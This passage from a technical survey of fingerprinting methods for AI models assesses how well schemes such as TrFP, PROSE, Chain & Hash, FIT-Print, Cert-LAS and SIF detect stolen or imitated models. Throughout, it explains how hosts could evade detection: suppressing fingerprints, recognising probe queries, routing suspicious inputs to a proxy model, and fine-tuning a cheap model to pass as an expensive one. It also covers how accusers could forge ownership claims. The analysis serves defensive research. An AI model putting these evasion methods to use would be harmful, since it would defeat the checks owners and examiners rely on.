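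TrFP, the method proposed in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, has an advantage here. It is a white-box method, so the examiner runs the probes on a private copy and the host never sees them during the test. The method measures how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer. If $h^{(l)}$ is the state before a layer and $h^{(l+1)}$ the state after it, one of its three measurements is

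$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\|h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}$$

A value of 0.2 means the layer changed the state by a fifth of its size. The other two measurements are the difference in $\rho$ between neighbouring layers and the total distance the state has moved since the first layer. All three depend only on lengths, which stay the same when a thief renumbers the model's units. The examiner takes these measurements for 200 probe texts and compares the two models' patterns.

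The designers then trained Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to evade detection, simulating a host who knew the entire method but had to guess the probes. Similarity to the source fell towards −1, the lowest possible score, on the host's own 200 texts, but stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the owner's 200 texts. The secrecy of the probes therefore provided nearly all of the protection.

However, the host guessed poorly. It trained on questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA dataset, while the owner used texts about toxic language from ToxiGen. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* lists ToxiGen as the method's default, so a real host who had read it would probably start there. The host also had only 200 texts. Training on thousands of texts from many sources might well lower the similarity on texts outside the training set, since more varied data usually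 helps other skills generalize. Repeating the experiment that way would need few resources and would test the method's resistance much better. An owner can also improve the odds by writing new probes for each dispute, since almost any few hundred texts will work.

In PROSE, the owner trains the model to organise the conclusions of its answers in particular ways when it deals with one subject, such as mathematics. Any new mathematics question can then serve as a probe, so there is no fixed list of probes to leak. The secret is the set of sentence structures, called templates, and the owner needs matches in more than 22 of 100 answers to claim a derived model. But whoever proves ownership in public may have to explain what counts as a match. The host would then know what to remove from every answer, and fresh questions would no longer help. For PROSE, unlike the counterfactual probes, a single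 disclosure could put the whole fingerprint at risk.

The host may not need to wait for a disclosure. In one test, 98 of 100 mathematics answers showed the fingerprint, while the designers put the rate in ordinary models at about 3% at most. A host with the weights can generate as many mathematics answers as it likes and compare them with another model's. *The Shape of Ownership* correctly argues that a single answer reveals little, but a pattern in nearly every answer may be visible across thousands. Domain-specific watermarks leaked in a similar way.

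### Passing for an ordinary user

Two of the newer black-box schemes still have probes that stand out. The targeted counterfactual method uses the same kind of automatic search that produced RoFL's strange text. Scattering the text through the question gave the lowest perplexity of the versions and rival methods in the paper's comparison. But a probe can be less strange than other fingerprints and still not pass for a customer's message, so the comparison with real users' messages by Nasery and colleagues is the more relevant test. The probes also ask for a single-letter answer, which is common in exams but rare in conversation.

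iSeal has a more serious problem, because its probes are strings of hexadecimal code. Xiong and colleagues count this as an advantage, since training on code interferes less with the model's ordinary language. But a host could probably spot such strings at least as easily as it spotted RoFL's probes, and few users would notice if a chatbot refused them. The scheme protects the content of a probe far better than it hides the fact that someone is asking one.

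PROSE and TOPF do better. TOPF needs no special questions. The owner collects the suspect model's answers to everyday tasks and calculates how probable each token is under the source model and under a few unrelated reference models. The owner then uses a small network trained on such patterns to judge whether the suspect is closer to the source than to the references. Twenty questions are enough for the main results.

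The experiments for both schemes take questions from public benchmarks such as GSM8K. Even a natural question is easy to recognise if it comes from a public benchmark, because the host can download the same benchmark. Owners could avoid this by writing their own questions.

The number of questions can also reveal an examiner. The providers in the distillation dispute identified suspicious accounts partly by how many queries each sent on one topic, and a host can watch for the same pattern. Twenty questions would hardly stand out, and neither would 100 if the owner spread them over several accounts and days. The data-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues used three million queries when only the model's text was available, and a host would be much more likely to notice that many.

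### What suppression costs the host

The third premise fails for most of the older schemes, since Nasery and colleagues usually evaded them while giving up less than 10% of a model's usefulness. It is also doubtful for embedded fingerprints in general, because their designers promise that the fingerprint is harmless. If the model works equally well without it, a host who knew exactly what to remove could do so with little loss of usefulness. Removal would seriously harm the model only if the host didn't know what to remove, so for these schemes the third premise depends on the first.

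Adding the PROSE fingerprint didn't lower average performance on six benchmarks. To escape detection, a host would have to bring the matches down from about 98 in 100 to 22 or fewer. This might not make the model much less useful, because the fingerprint lies in how the concluding sentence is organised, and most users of a mathematics assistant only want the right number. Translating answers into another language and back didn't remove the fingerprint, because translation preserves meaning and the structure depends on meaning. A host that targeted the concluding sentences might do better, but the published experiments don't show how much that would degrade the answers.

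A fingerprint can make the owner's own model perform worse. Embedding iSeal lowered Mistral-7B's score on a language benchmark from 64% to 55%, a relative loss of 14%. Evading most of the ten older schemes reduced a model's performance by less than that, although the two studies used different benchmarks. iSeal lowered the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model by only one percentage point, so the loss may be acceptable for larger models.

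The third premise is more plausible for intrinsic fingerprints, because their signal comes from the same training that made the model useful. In the TrFP experiment, stronger attacks on the fingerprint damaged the model more and more but lowered the score on the owner's probes only slightly. For Falcon3-7B, doubling the attack strength from 5 to 10 made the model much worse and gained the host almost nothing. This is the best evidence for the premise among the five schemes, although the host in the experiment was training on the wrong kind of text.

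A thief could also avoid the inherited weights by distilling the stolen model into a new one. The paper that introduced counterfactual fingerprints reports a test of this, with Mistral-7B as the teacher and a Llama 2 model as the student. The student reached 69% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, compared with the teacher's 79%. Distillation also didn't fully hide the student's origin, because the fingerprint's AUC for the student rose from 0.31 before distillation to 0.88 afterwards. This was a single student trained on about 2,500 answers, and a more patient thief could presumably close much of the accuracy gap. It is hard to predict whether the fingerprint would then become stronger or weaker.

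The same designers also derive a lower limit on the gap between the scores of derived and independent models. The derivation relies on the assumption that a derived model weakens the source's preference for each unlikely answer by no more than a fixed amount. That may be reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning. But a host who wants to evade detection will try to weaken the preference further, so the limit gives no protection against adaptive evasion unless someone also shows that doing so requires substantial resources.

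With some models, a host may evade detection without trying. The counterfactual fingerprints of one Llama 3 model matched 45% of the time in its derived models and 29% of the time in independent ones, so a host would have only a small difference to hide. TOPF detected every derived model of Qwen2.5-7B at a 3% false positive rate, but only 54% for Llama 3.1-8B. Nearly half of the Llama derivatives therefore went undetected after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging or a new system prompt, with no attempt at evasion.

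## Forged ownership claims and imitated fingerprints

Some false matches are deliberate. An accuser can manufacture evidence against an independent model, perhaps to demand a licence fee or embarrass a competitor. A host can make one model pass for another, for example to charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. A false positive rate measured with honest accusers and hosts counts only accidental matches, so it doesn't show how often either kind of deception would succeed.

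### Evidence that fits every model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe a dispute between an accuser and a suspect, decided by a judge. The accuser gives the judge a source model, a set of probes $x_i$ and the wrong answer $y_i$ that it expects to each. The judge runs the probes on the suspect model $F$ and calculates the share of expected answers:

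$$\text{score}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}[F(x_i) = y_i]$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, the accuser wins. The judge checks the answers but not how the accuser found the probes, so a dishonest accuser can choose probes that trigger mistakes almost every model makes, rather than mistakes made only by the source model and its copies. Such probes exist because an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others trained on similar data, a property called transferability.

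Liu and colleagues found this weakness in all 16 schemes they surveyed, and tested forged claims against six of them. The table covers five of those six, each with 100 forged probes. In the CIFAR-10 test, the two models had different architectures and shared no training images. The other target was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial service for analysing faces. The strict threshold is the lowest score of any known copy, and the middle threshold is halfway between that score and the highest score of any independent model.

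| Scheme | CIFAR-10: forged probes matched | Middle / strict threshold | Rekognition: forged probes matched | Middle / strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 94.3% | 29.0% / 48.0% | 68.4% | 42.4% / 59.0% |
| EWE | 69.3% | 32.9% / 64.0% | 68.0% | 2.9% / 2.0% |
| Li | 94.3% | 61.5% / 100% | 68.4% | 55.5% / 56.0% |
| DAWN | 69.3% | 38.5% / 76.0% | 68.0% | 26.0% / 45.0% |
| Lukas | 94.3% | 57.5% / 87.0% | 68.4% | 28.5% / 36.0% |

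Every forged claim passed the middle threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most realistic. They write that only Li's scheme resisted forgery under the strict threshold, but by their own figures DAWN also did in this CIFAR-10 test. The Rekognition result is a little less impressive than it looks because the task had only two labels, so any mistake counted as a match. EWE's thresholds were also close to zero because its mark barely survived in real copies, so the scheme would have been useless there even without forged claims.

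The sixth scheme was dataset inference, which already produces accidental false matches on CIFAR-10, so forgery adds little there. The effect of forgery is clearer on Amazon's Rekognition. An honest test scored 0 out of 100, showing no sign that Amazon had used the accuser's data, while the forged claim scored 99.9.

The accuser doesn't need a very good model. On CIFAR-10, a source model with 75% accuracy was enough to pass the middle threshold against a suspect model with 86%. But Liu and colleagues assumed that the accuser had data similar to the suspect's training data, so false claims may be harder to make against models trained on rare or private data.

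### Probes chosen to make models agree

Some fingerprints have no expected answers and only measure how similarly two models respond. An accuser can fake a match by using unusually easy probes, which any good model answers correctly and with high confidence. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on three of the image methods that Godinot and colleagues had compared.

The attack clearly worked on ModelDiff. For models that recognise dog breeds, the average distance between the source and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real derivatives. Shao and colleagues call all three methods vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker for the other two. With ZestOfLIME, the independent models remained further from the source than the derivatives were. SAC's distances hardly changed, and it barely separated the two groups of dog models even before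 the attack.

White-box tests that depend on inputs can have the same problem. HuRef's matrix products involve a set of input tokens, and Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, found tokens that raised the similarity between Llama 2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%. With REEF, changing the dataset raised Llama 2's similarity to seven unrelated models from 0.19–0.24 to 0.59–0.68. Real derivatives scored at least 0.92 in the *SELF* comparison, however, so an accuser using REEF this way would also need a judge who set the threshold too low.

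SELF uses only the weights, so an accuser has no probes to choose. It compares the singular values of $W_Q W_K^\top$ and the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the attention query and key matrices. These values stay the same when a thief reorders the model's channels. In comparisons with Llama 2, models derived from it had distances below 24, and unrelated models had distances above 34. An accuser could still alter their own model to resemble the suspect. That requires the suspect's weights, so the judge should ask for proof that the accuser's model existed first.

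### What a dated commitment proves

A commitment can provide that proof without revealing the model or probes. Suppose a laboratory called Alder finishes a model in March. It puts the weights, the probes, the expected answers, its name and a long random number into one file. It then runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, here "7c1e…a9". Alder posts the string on a public noticeboard that records the date, and keeps the file private.

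In June, a company called Birch releases a model, and in September Alder accuses it of theft. Alder gives the file to the judge, who hashes it and gets "7c1e…a9" again. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the judge knows that Alder chose its probes by March and can't have designed them after studying the model Birch released in June.

The date check doesn't stop an accuser who prepares probes that fit almost any model. The forged claims in the table would all have passed it, because the accuser made them without access to the suspect model. Alder could also post 1,000 commitments in March and reveal only the one that happens to match. A registry would have to limit the number of commitments for each model, or at least report that number to the judge.

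The registration date also doesn't show who trained the model. Suppose Birch had stolen a nearly finished copy from Alder in January and registered it in February. Both parties would then have a valid commitment and probes that match the disputed model. Liu et al. and Shao et al. would both favor the earlier registration, so Birch would win the dispute.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, suggest looking for embedded fingerprints in earlier versions of the model. Suppose one developer publishes a fingerprinted model, a second fine-tunes it and adds another fingerprint, and a third builds on the result. The first two developers can both claim the third's model. But the second developer's model contains both fingerprints, while the first developer's contains only its own. In the case of Alder and Birch, this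 check would identify Alder as the owner if Alder had embedded its fingerprint before the theft.

Forged probes can make the honest party look like the copier in this check. If Birch registers probes that fit every model, they will match Alder's model, while Alder's genuine probes won't match Birch's. The judge therefore has to rule out such probes before comparing the two claims.

Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can compute its intrinsic fingerprint and claim to be the owner, because nothing in the fingerprint identifies who trained the model.

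### Letting a hash choose the answers

Chain & Hash takes away the accuser's freedom to choose the expected answers. The owner writes a list $Q$ of ten questions and a list $R$ of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". A hash then picks the number of the reply to each question $q_i$:

$$j_i = \text{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256$$

The owner trains the model to give these replies. The double bars mean the texts are joined, so changing one word in one question changes the expected replies to all ten. An accuser therefore can't keep the required replies fixed while adjusting a question until other models give them. DAWN is weaker in this respect because its rule for choosing wrong labels, which also uses a secret key, deliberately ignores small changes to an image. An accuser can therefore alter the image and keep the label.

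The judge requires only two correct replies out of ten. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives each expected reply once in 1,000 tries, and calculate a false positive rate of 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000. The chance of guessing all ten replies is much lower, at $(1/256)^{10}$, or about $10^{-24}$.

That rate applies to one list of questions fixed in advance. An accuser who can query the suspect model might privately try many lists and show the judge only one that works. This would take about 22,000 attempts on average, which is too few for the cryptographic security that Russinovich and colleagues claim. They infer this security from the properties of the hash and don't test an attack. Chain & Hash therefore also needs a commitment made before the suspect model is available, and a limit on how many lists an owner can register.

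Requiring five correct replies would lower the false positive rate to about one in four trillion under the same assumption. An unaltered copy that gives each reply 90% of the time would still pass more than 99.9% of the time. But when Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a fingerprinted model's answers, only two of the ten fingerprints survived, too few to pass. The low threshold helps catch thieves who disguise a model's answers, but it also makes forgery easier.

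### Fixing the target in advance

FIT-Print asks the owner to register a target pattern, by default a small picture made of 256 black and white squares. The owner adjusts the probes until the source model's responses, read as bits, spell out the picture. The judge accepts a suspect model as derived if it gets at most 80 bits wrong. If an independent model's bits were coin flips, the probability of this would be

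$$\sum_{d=0}^{80}\binom{256}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} \le 10^{-9}$$

FIT-Print recognised all 48 derived image classifiers and made no false match in 144 independent pairs, although all the pairs came from four source models. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser who used independent models to make the probes transfer better, but the forged fingerprints still failed to match other independent models.

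The limit of $10^{-9}$ applies only to accidental matches, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof against deliberate false claims. The coin-flip assumption behind the limit can also fail. When the judge saw only the top label, independent models got 37–40% of the bits wrong on average, which is much closer to the 31.6% threshold than the 50% used in the formula.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues also suggest that a fixed target may not be enough. EWE and DAWN require a particular wrong label, while the other three schemes in the table let the accuser choose. On CIFAR-10, the fixed label made forgery harder, with 69% of probes matching instead of 94%. But in the equivalent ImageNet test, 88% matched with a fixed label and 73% without. A 256-bit pattern is harder to match than one label, but finding out how much harder would require forgery attempts by people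 other than its designers.

It is also unclear how well FIT-Print would resist forged claims against language models. Shao and colleagues showed that GPT-2 and BERT, two small, older models, could produce the target pattern, but they didn't report any forged claims against text models. The method also relies on a trusted registry, which doesn't exist yet.

### A judge who checks or writes the probes

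A more direct remedy is for the judge to test the accuser's probes on several models known to be independent, and reject the claim if the probes match those models too. The same check would have prevented the accidental false match between Solar and GLM. An accuser who files many claims could learn to get past the judge's models, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting claims or making them expensive.

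In *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, a set of slides about the same research, Szyller notes that the judge can spread the cost of these models over many disputes. A judge could hardly afford to train new language models but could use public ones. An accuser could then download the same models and design probes that don't match them. With a dated commitment, however, those probes would also have to match a suspect model the accuser had never seen, which should be much harder.

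For an intrinsic fingerprint, the judge can also write the probes if a dispute arises, so the accuser only has to commit to the source model. This removes the accuser's main opportunity to cheat and adds little work when there is no dispute. It doesn't work for dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand, or for DAWN, whose probes come from customers' queries. For most embedded fingerprints, a judge would have to choose the secret questions for every model before release, as in iSeal.

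A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the official procedure would have to cover the training of the source model, because the accuser could otherwise manipulate that model to produce the desired probes. Liu and colleagues consider such a proof far too computationally demanding.

Developers can also protect their models with adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 test, this cut the share of forged probes that matched from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold for Adi's scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Training takes 3 to 30 times longer, and the innocent developer would have to pay for it.

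### A cheap model that imitates an expensive one

In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) study a dishonest host who advertises a strong model but serves a weaker one. In their attack, GhostPrint, the host fine-tunes the weak model to answer like the strong one, using a method that takes little compute and adds a small set of weights. Zhang and colleagues assume the host knows the fingerprinting method and the kind of questions an examiner asks, but not the exact questions.

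They tested three detectors: LLMmap and Model Equality Testing, both described earlier, and LLM-idiosyncrasies, a classifier that recognises a model by its writing. The table shows how often each detector accepted the weak model as the strong one before and after fine-tuning, with the acceptance rate for the real strong model in brackets. B stands for billion parameters.

| Weak model and its target | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
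|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 2B as Gemma-1.1 7B | 12% → 95% (92%) | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 23% (100%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% (81%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 33% → 40% (97%) |
| Phi-3 3.8B as Phi-3 14B | 6% → 80% (91%) | 29% → 64% (77%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |
| Gemma-1.1 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% (80%) | 1% → 95% (100%) | 0% → 33% (97%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma-1.1 7B | 0% → 6% (97%) | 1% → 97% (99%) | 0% → 7% (87%) |

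Within a family, LLMmap accepted the imitation nearly as often as the real model. Across families, it almost never accepted the imitation, while LLM-idiosyncrasies did so nearly every time. Model Equality Testing resisted imitation best overall. Its results are in steps of 1/30, which suggests 30 trials per entry, so the rise from 33% to 40% would be only two more acceptances. The abstract's claim that weak models "consistently bypass" these methods is too strong.

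Zhang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and no live paid services. Their study therefore shows that this kind of fraud is possible, but not that any provider commits it.

### Matches without inheritance

The cross-family results matter most for theft detection. The fine-tuned Gemma model inherited no weights from Qwen2 7B, but the LLM-idiosyncrasies classifier misidentified it as Qwen2 95% of the time. An owner who used that classifier to look for stolen copies would flag a model that had only learned to write like the source, and the match would be evidence of distillation rather than copied weights. A model can even pick up another's style temporarily from the conversation it is continuing.

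Someone with a stolen model might also fine-tune it to imitate a freely licensed one, then point to the match as an innocent explanation. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but the technique would be much the same.

White-box tests are the strongest defense against imitated fingerprints when the weights are available, because training a Gemma model to write like Qwen doesn't give it Qwen's weights. An embedded fingerprint with secret questions should also help, because an imitator who has seen only ordinary answers can't learn the answers to the secret questions.

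Examiners with only black-box access can ask more varied questions that a host can't predict. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small update can't make a weaker layer match a stronger one on every input, though it can come close on a narrow set of inputs. The proof covers one weight matrix at a time, so it supports varying the questions but doesn't guarantee that this will expose an imitation.

Examiners can also test ability, because the imitations were less capable than the models they imitated. The fine-tuned Gemma solved 9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 50% for the model it imitated. The gap was smaller for Phi-3, at 78% and 86%, but a test of about 220 new problems of similar difficulty would detect it nine times in ten, with a 5% false alarm rate. The examiner would have to write new problems, because a host could recognise public ones and send them to the strong model. A simple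 version of this trick, without any fine-tuning of the weak model, fooled LLMmap in 35–70% of tests when both models came from the same family, but never when they came from different families.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, propose a check based on token probabilities. Just before its final layer, a language model scales its internal state to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, so all the model's outputs lie on that surface:

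$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta), \qquad \|\hat{x}\| = 1$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the scaled state, $\ell$ is the list of token scores, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. An examiner who knows these weights can reverse the calculation and check whether the length is 1. Someone without them would have to reconstruct the ellipsoid from the model's outputs, which takes time that grows with the sixth power of the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a tiny model of width 64, but a width of 4,096 would take about 70 billion times as long. They can't rule out a faster method, so they call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable.

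This check could expose a host who passes off a cheap model as a closed one, if the service returns enough probabilities and the examiner has the secret weights. It doesn't protect open models, because anyone can read their final layer and use it to forge the signature. It is also little use for finding stolen models that have been altered. The signature distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 7B even from the checkpoint saved just before it, so a little fine-tuning would probably change it.

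## Fingerprints for image generators, multimodal models and other systems

Most fingerprinting experiments use image classifiers or language models. Their results carry over to an image generator or a speech model only if four conditions hold. The examiner must be able to compare the two models' outputs. A copy must respond to a repeated probe in much the same way each time, despite any random sampling. Enough independent models must exist to show how often a match happens by chance. Researchers must also know how thieves are likely to alter a copy, so they can test the method on those alterations.

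Image classifiers meet all four conditions. Their outputs are easy to compare because the labels come from a fixed list, as in the AnaFP method by Yang and colleagues. A classifier gives the same image the same label every time, and researchers can train a hundred independent classifiers and try the usual alterations on each copy. Language models meet the conditions less well, partly because independent models are expensive to train. The team that designed TOPF, a separate group also listed as Yang and colleagues, says random sampling makes many text fingerprints unreliable.

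Even a new way of training classifiers can make a method fail. In MOVE, the owner repaints some training images in an unusual style and later checks whether the suspect model has learned that style. MOVE was designed for classifiers trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues, who designed Holmes, found it ineffective for fine-tuned classifiers, because what a model learned in pretraining interferes with learning the style.

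### Prompts that keep producing the same image

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The random seed sets the starting noise, so the same prompt normally produces a different picture with each new seed. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the seed hardly matters and the model keeps producing nearly the same picture, often because it has memorized a training image. One such prompt for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is "Pencil pleat curtains in collection Jupiter, fabric: 127-00".

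To measure collapse, the examiner generates $K$ images from one prompt with different seeds and averages the similarity $s$ of all pairs:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(x_i, x_j)$$

The similarity score comes from a network that other researchers trained to detect copied images. By default, the examiner uses four prompts and four seeds, so the whole test takes 16 images. The owner has already measured $\bar{s}$ for 50 ordinary prompts on the source model. If these have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the four fingerprint prompts average $\bar{s}_f$ on the suspect, the test statistic is

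$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_f - \mu_0}{\sigma_0\sqrt{1 + 1/50}}$$

Huang and colleagues declare a match when the p-value is below $10^{-4}$, so $\bar{s}_f$ must be about four standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts.

This p-value is not a false positive rate. The null hypothesis is that the suspect responds to the fingerprint prompts as the source responds to ordinary ones, and an independent model could violate it by memorizing the same popular image. A service that fixed its random seed would also match every owner's fingerprint, because it would return the same picture every time. The examiner could rule out a fixed seed by also sending the suspect a few ordinary prompts, but the procedure doesn't require it.

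The best evidence on false matches comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained four diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, data and training schedule, changing only the random seed. To encourage memorization, they showed all four models the same 500 images about ten times as often as the rest. Each model's fingerprint still matched that model much more strongly than the other three. Most language-model benchmarks lack independent models this closely matched, but the experiment included only four. Longer training might also lead all four to memorize the same images, which would make their fingerprints harder to tell apart.

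There is much less evidence from full-sized models. With black-box access, Huang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 against each other and found no false match in either direction. TVN, an earlier method that adds an optimized string of tokens to the prompt, mistook version 2.1 for version 1.4. With white-box access, the examiner can skip the text and feed the model an embedding, the list of numbers a model converts a prompt into. The owner adjusts the embedding until different seeds produce the same picture, which takes about 25 seconds. Huang and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DeciDiffusion, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3, but the last two use embeddings that don't fit the other models.

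That leaves four comparisons between different full-sized models. All four involve Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none produced a false match. Together they provide only as much independent evidence as a single pair, so by the earlier calculation the actual false positive rate could be as high as 95%.

The fingerprint survives ordinary changes well. Huang and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision, pruned 10% to 30% of them, and tested three fine-tuned models. The test recognised the altered model in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was DeciDiffusion with 30% of its weights pruned, which could no longer produce meaningful pictures.

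They also simulated a host who knows about the fingerprint and tries to restore variety, using four existing techniques on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None defeated the test, but the remaining margin is smaller than the p-values suggest. Without interference, the p-value was about $10^{-20}$, or a score roughly 16 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. SAIL, which adjusts the starting noise, raised the p-value to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or about five standard deviations, and the threshold is four. It doubled the time per image from 1.7 to 3.4 seconds and made the pictures fit their prompts only slightly worse. A host willing to accept a little more damage might well get below the threshold.

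It is also unclear how well the black-box test works on newer models, whose developers remove duplicate training images to prevent memorization. Huang and colleagues expect a few collapsing prompts to remain, and the owner needs only four. But they tested natural prompts only on the two older models. They also tried three techniques for turning optimized embeddings back into text, and all three failed.

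### A guarantee against small changes to the weights

*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that its embedded fingerprint for image generators survives certain changes. No intrinsic fingerprint for these models has come with such a proof so far. The owner keeps a private copy of a diffusion model and uses it to classify pictures as cats or dogs. The owner then trains the model for release so that its cats still look like cats, but the private classifier's output shifts slightly towards "dog". The owner can test for the fingerprint with an ordinary prompt such as "a photo of a cat", rather than a secret one.

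During this training, the owner repeatedly adds random noise to the weights so that the signal doesn't depend on their exact values. The owner adds more noise to the layers that fine-tuning tends to change most. To verify ownership, a trusted authority obtains the suspect's weights, adds noise to them many times, generates pictures and counts how often the classifier gives the label the owner trained for. With the standard settings, the classifier gave that label about 12.5% of the time for an unmarked Stable Diffusion 1.4 and practically always for the marked one. The threshold for confirming ownership was 42.6%.

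Suppose someone changes the weights of layer $l$ by $\delta^l$, and $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the noise for that layer. The theorem guarantees successful verification, at a 5% significance level, for every change that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_l \frac{\|\delta^l\|^2}{\sigma_l^2}} \le R$$

The guarantee holds for changes in any direction, including the worst one a thief could find. With the standard noise level, $R$ was 1.48, compared with 0.81 when every layer got the same noise.

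The certified radius of 1.48 is measured in units of the noise in a single weight, which averages 0.01. If the noise is even across weights, the certified range covers a total change to the model of only about 0.015, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has roughly 860 million weights in its main network, so changing each of them by one millionth gives a total of 0.029, which is outside that range. Rounding a full-precision model to half precision would probably exceed it too.

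In practice, the guarantee therefore does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and quantization, or models distilled from the marked one. For these changes, the evidence is experimental. Qi and colleagues detected the signal in over 99% of tests after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four image collections, while an older scheme, WatermarkDM, had failed completely on all four by then. The signal also survived 8-bit storage and moderate pruning, but it weakened at 4 bits.

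The attacks meant to remove the signal also seem to lie outside the guarantee. Qi and colleagues allowed total changes of 0.2 to 0.8. Even a change of 0.2 would fall within the certified range only if it were concentrated in layers with more than 13 times the average noise. At 0.8, they still detected the signal in 96.5% of tests using a measure based on the classifier's confidence. But the certificate uses a stricter test based on the classifier's labels, which succeeded only 67% of the time.

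The proof also requires access to the weights. An examiner who can only query a service can't add noise to its model, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. They describe the method without noise as highly effective in practice, which is true for fine-tuning. But in their table, a deliberate change of 0.2 reduced its detection to zero, while SleeperMark, an older scheme, still detected 99.9% at that size.

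Finally, the guarantee covers missed copies but not false accusations. Qi and colleagues tested 11 unmarked models, and none reached the threshold. The highest was a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, at 31%. Another of their tables implies a rate of about 11% for the same model, so the measurement may be noisier than the precise threshold suggests.

Nine of the 11 were fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, which Qi and colleagues describe as versions with the same initial weights and different amounts of further training. An embedded signal can distinguish such versions because only one of them contains it. Collapsed generation did not distinguish between them. Huang and colleagues counted Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a derivative of 1.4 and found a strong match, but a common ancestor would explain the match just as well.

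### Trigger images with ordinary answers

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Its answers vary with sampling, as in any language model, but the model's owner can hide a probe in the image. An earlier method, PLA, alters a photograph slightly so that the source model gives an absurd answer. For example, when asked to describe a skier in detail, the model replies "CVPR conference".

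Such an answer is easy to notice. *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows how a host could catch it with a small public model that answers every question alongside the stolen one. If the question looks very unnatural, or the two answers have almost no words in common, the host sends the small model's answer instead. The check adds about 14% to the computation and affects fewer than 5% of ordinary queries. It cut PLA's matches to 7% of probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it removed two older text-based fingerprints completely.

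SIF, the replacement that Zhao and colleagues propose, hides the signal in an ordinary answer. As in the text watermarks for detecting distillation, the signal is a preference for secretly chosen "green" tokens. The owner doesn't change the model, but adjusts the photograph until the model describes it correctly with more green tokens than usual. No colour value moves by more than 16 steps out of 255. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and an answer of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, the score is

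$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, 65 green tokens out of 100 give a $z$ of 3. About 85% of SIF's probes still worked despite the host's filter, because the answer still describes the picture. GPT-4.1, used as a stricter filter, flagged 4% of SIF's exchanges as suspicious and 86% of PLA's.

Zhao and colleagues built 200 probes for each source model. The table shows the share that still matched after various changes.

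| Change | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit storage | 89% | 98% |
| 4-bit storage | 49% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning, six versions | 31–67% | 43–89% |

SIF did better than PLA in all of these tests. For each source, Zhao and colleagues also tried four unrelated models, including a larger or smaller model from the same family, and found no matches.

But the zero match rate for unrelated models may mean very little. Zhao and colleagues set each probe's threshold at the highest score of any unrelated model in a calibration group, so no model in that group can exceed it, although a new unrelated model could. If there were four calibration models and a fifth was no different from them, the fifth would have the highest score on about one probe in five. Its match rate would be about 20%, which would make the 31% for a fine-tuned copy less convincing. Zhao and colleagues could measure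 the real rate with their existing data by setting the thresholds with all but one of the unrelated models and testing the one left out.

The same background rate also makes SIF's results on altered images worse. When the host compressed the images as JPEG files, only 18% of SIF's probes on LLaVA still matched, and when it shrank them, 23% did. Many services routinely do both without trying to hide anything. Zhao and colleagues present SIF as a quick first check and say that a legal case would also need records such as training logs.

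### Speech, graphs and control policies

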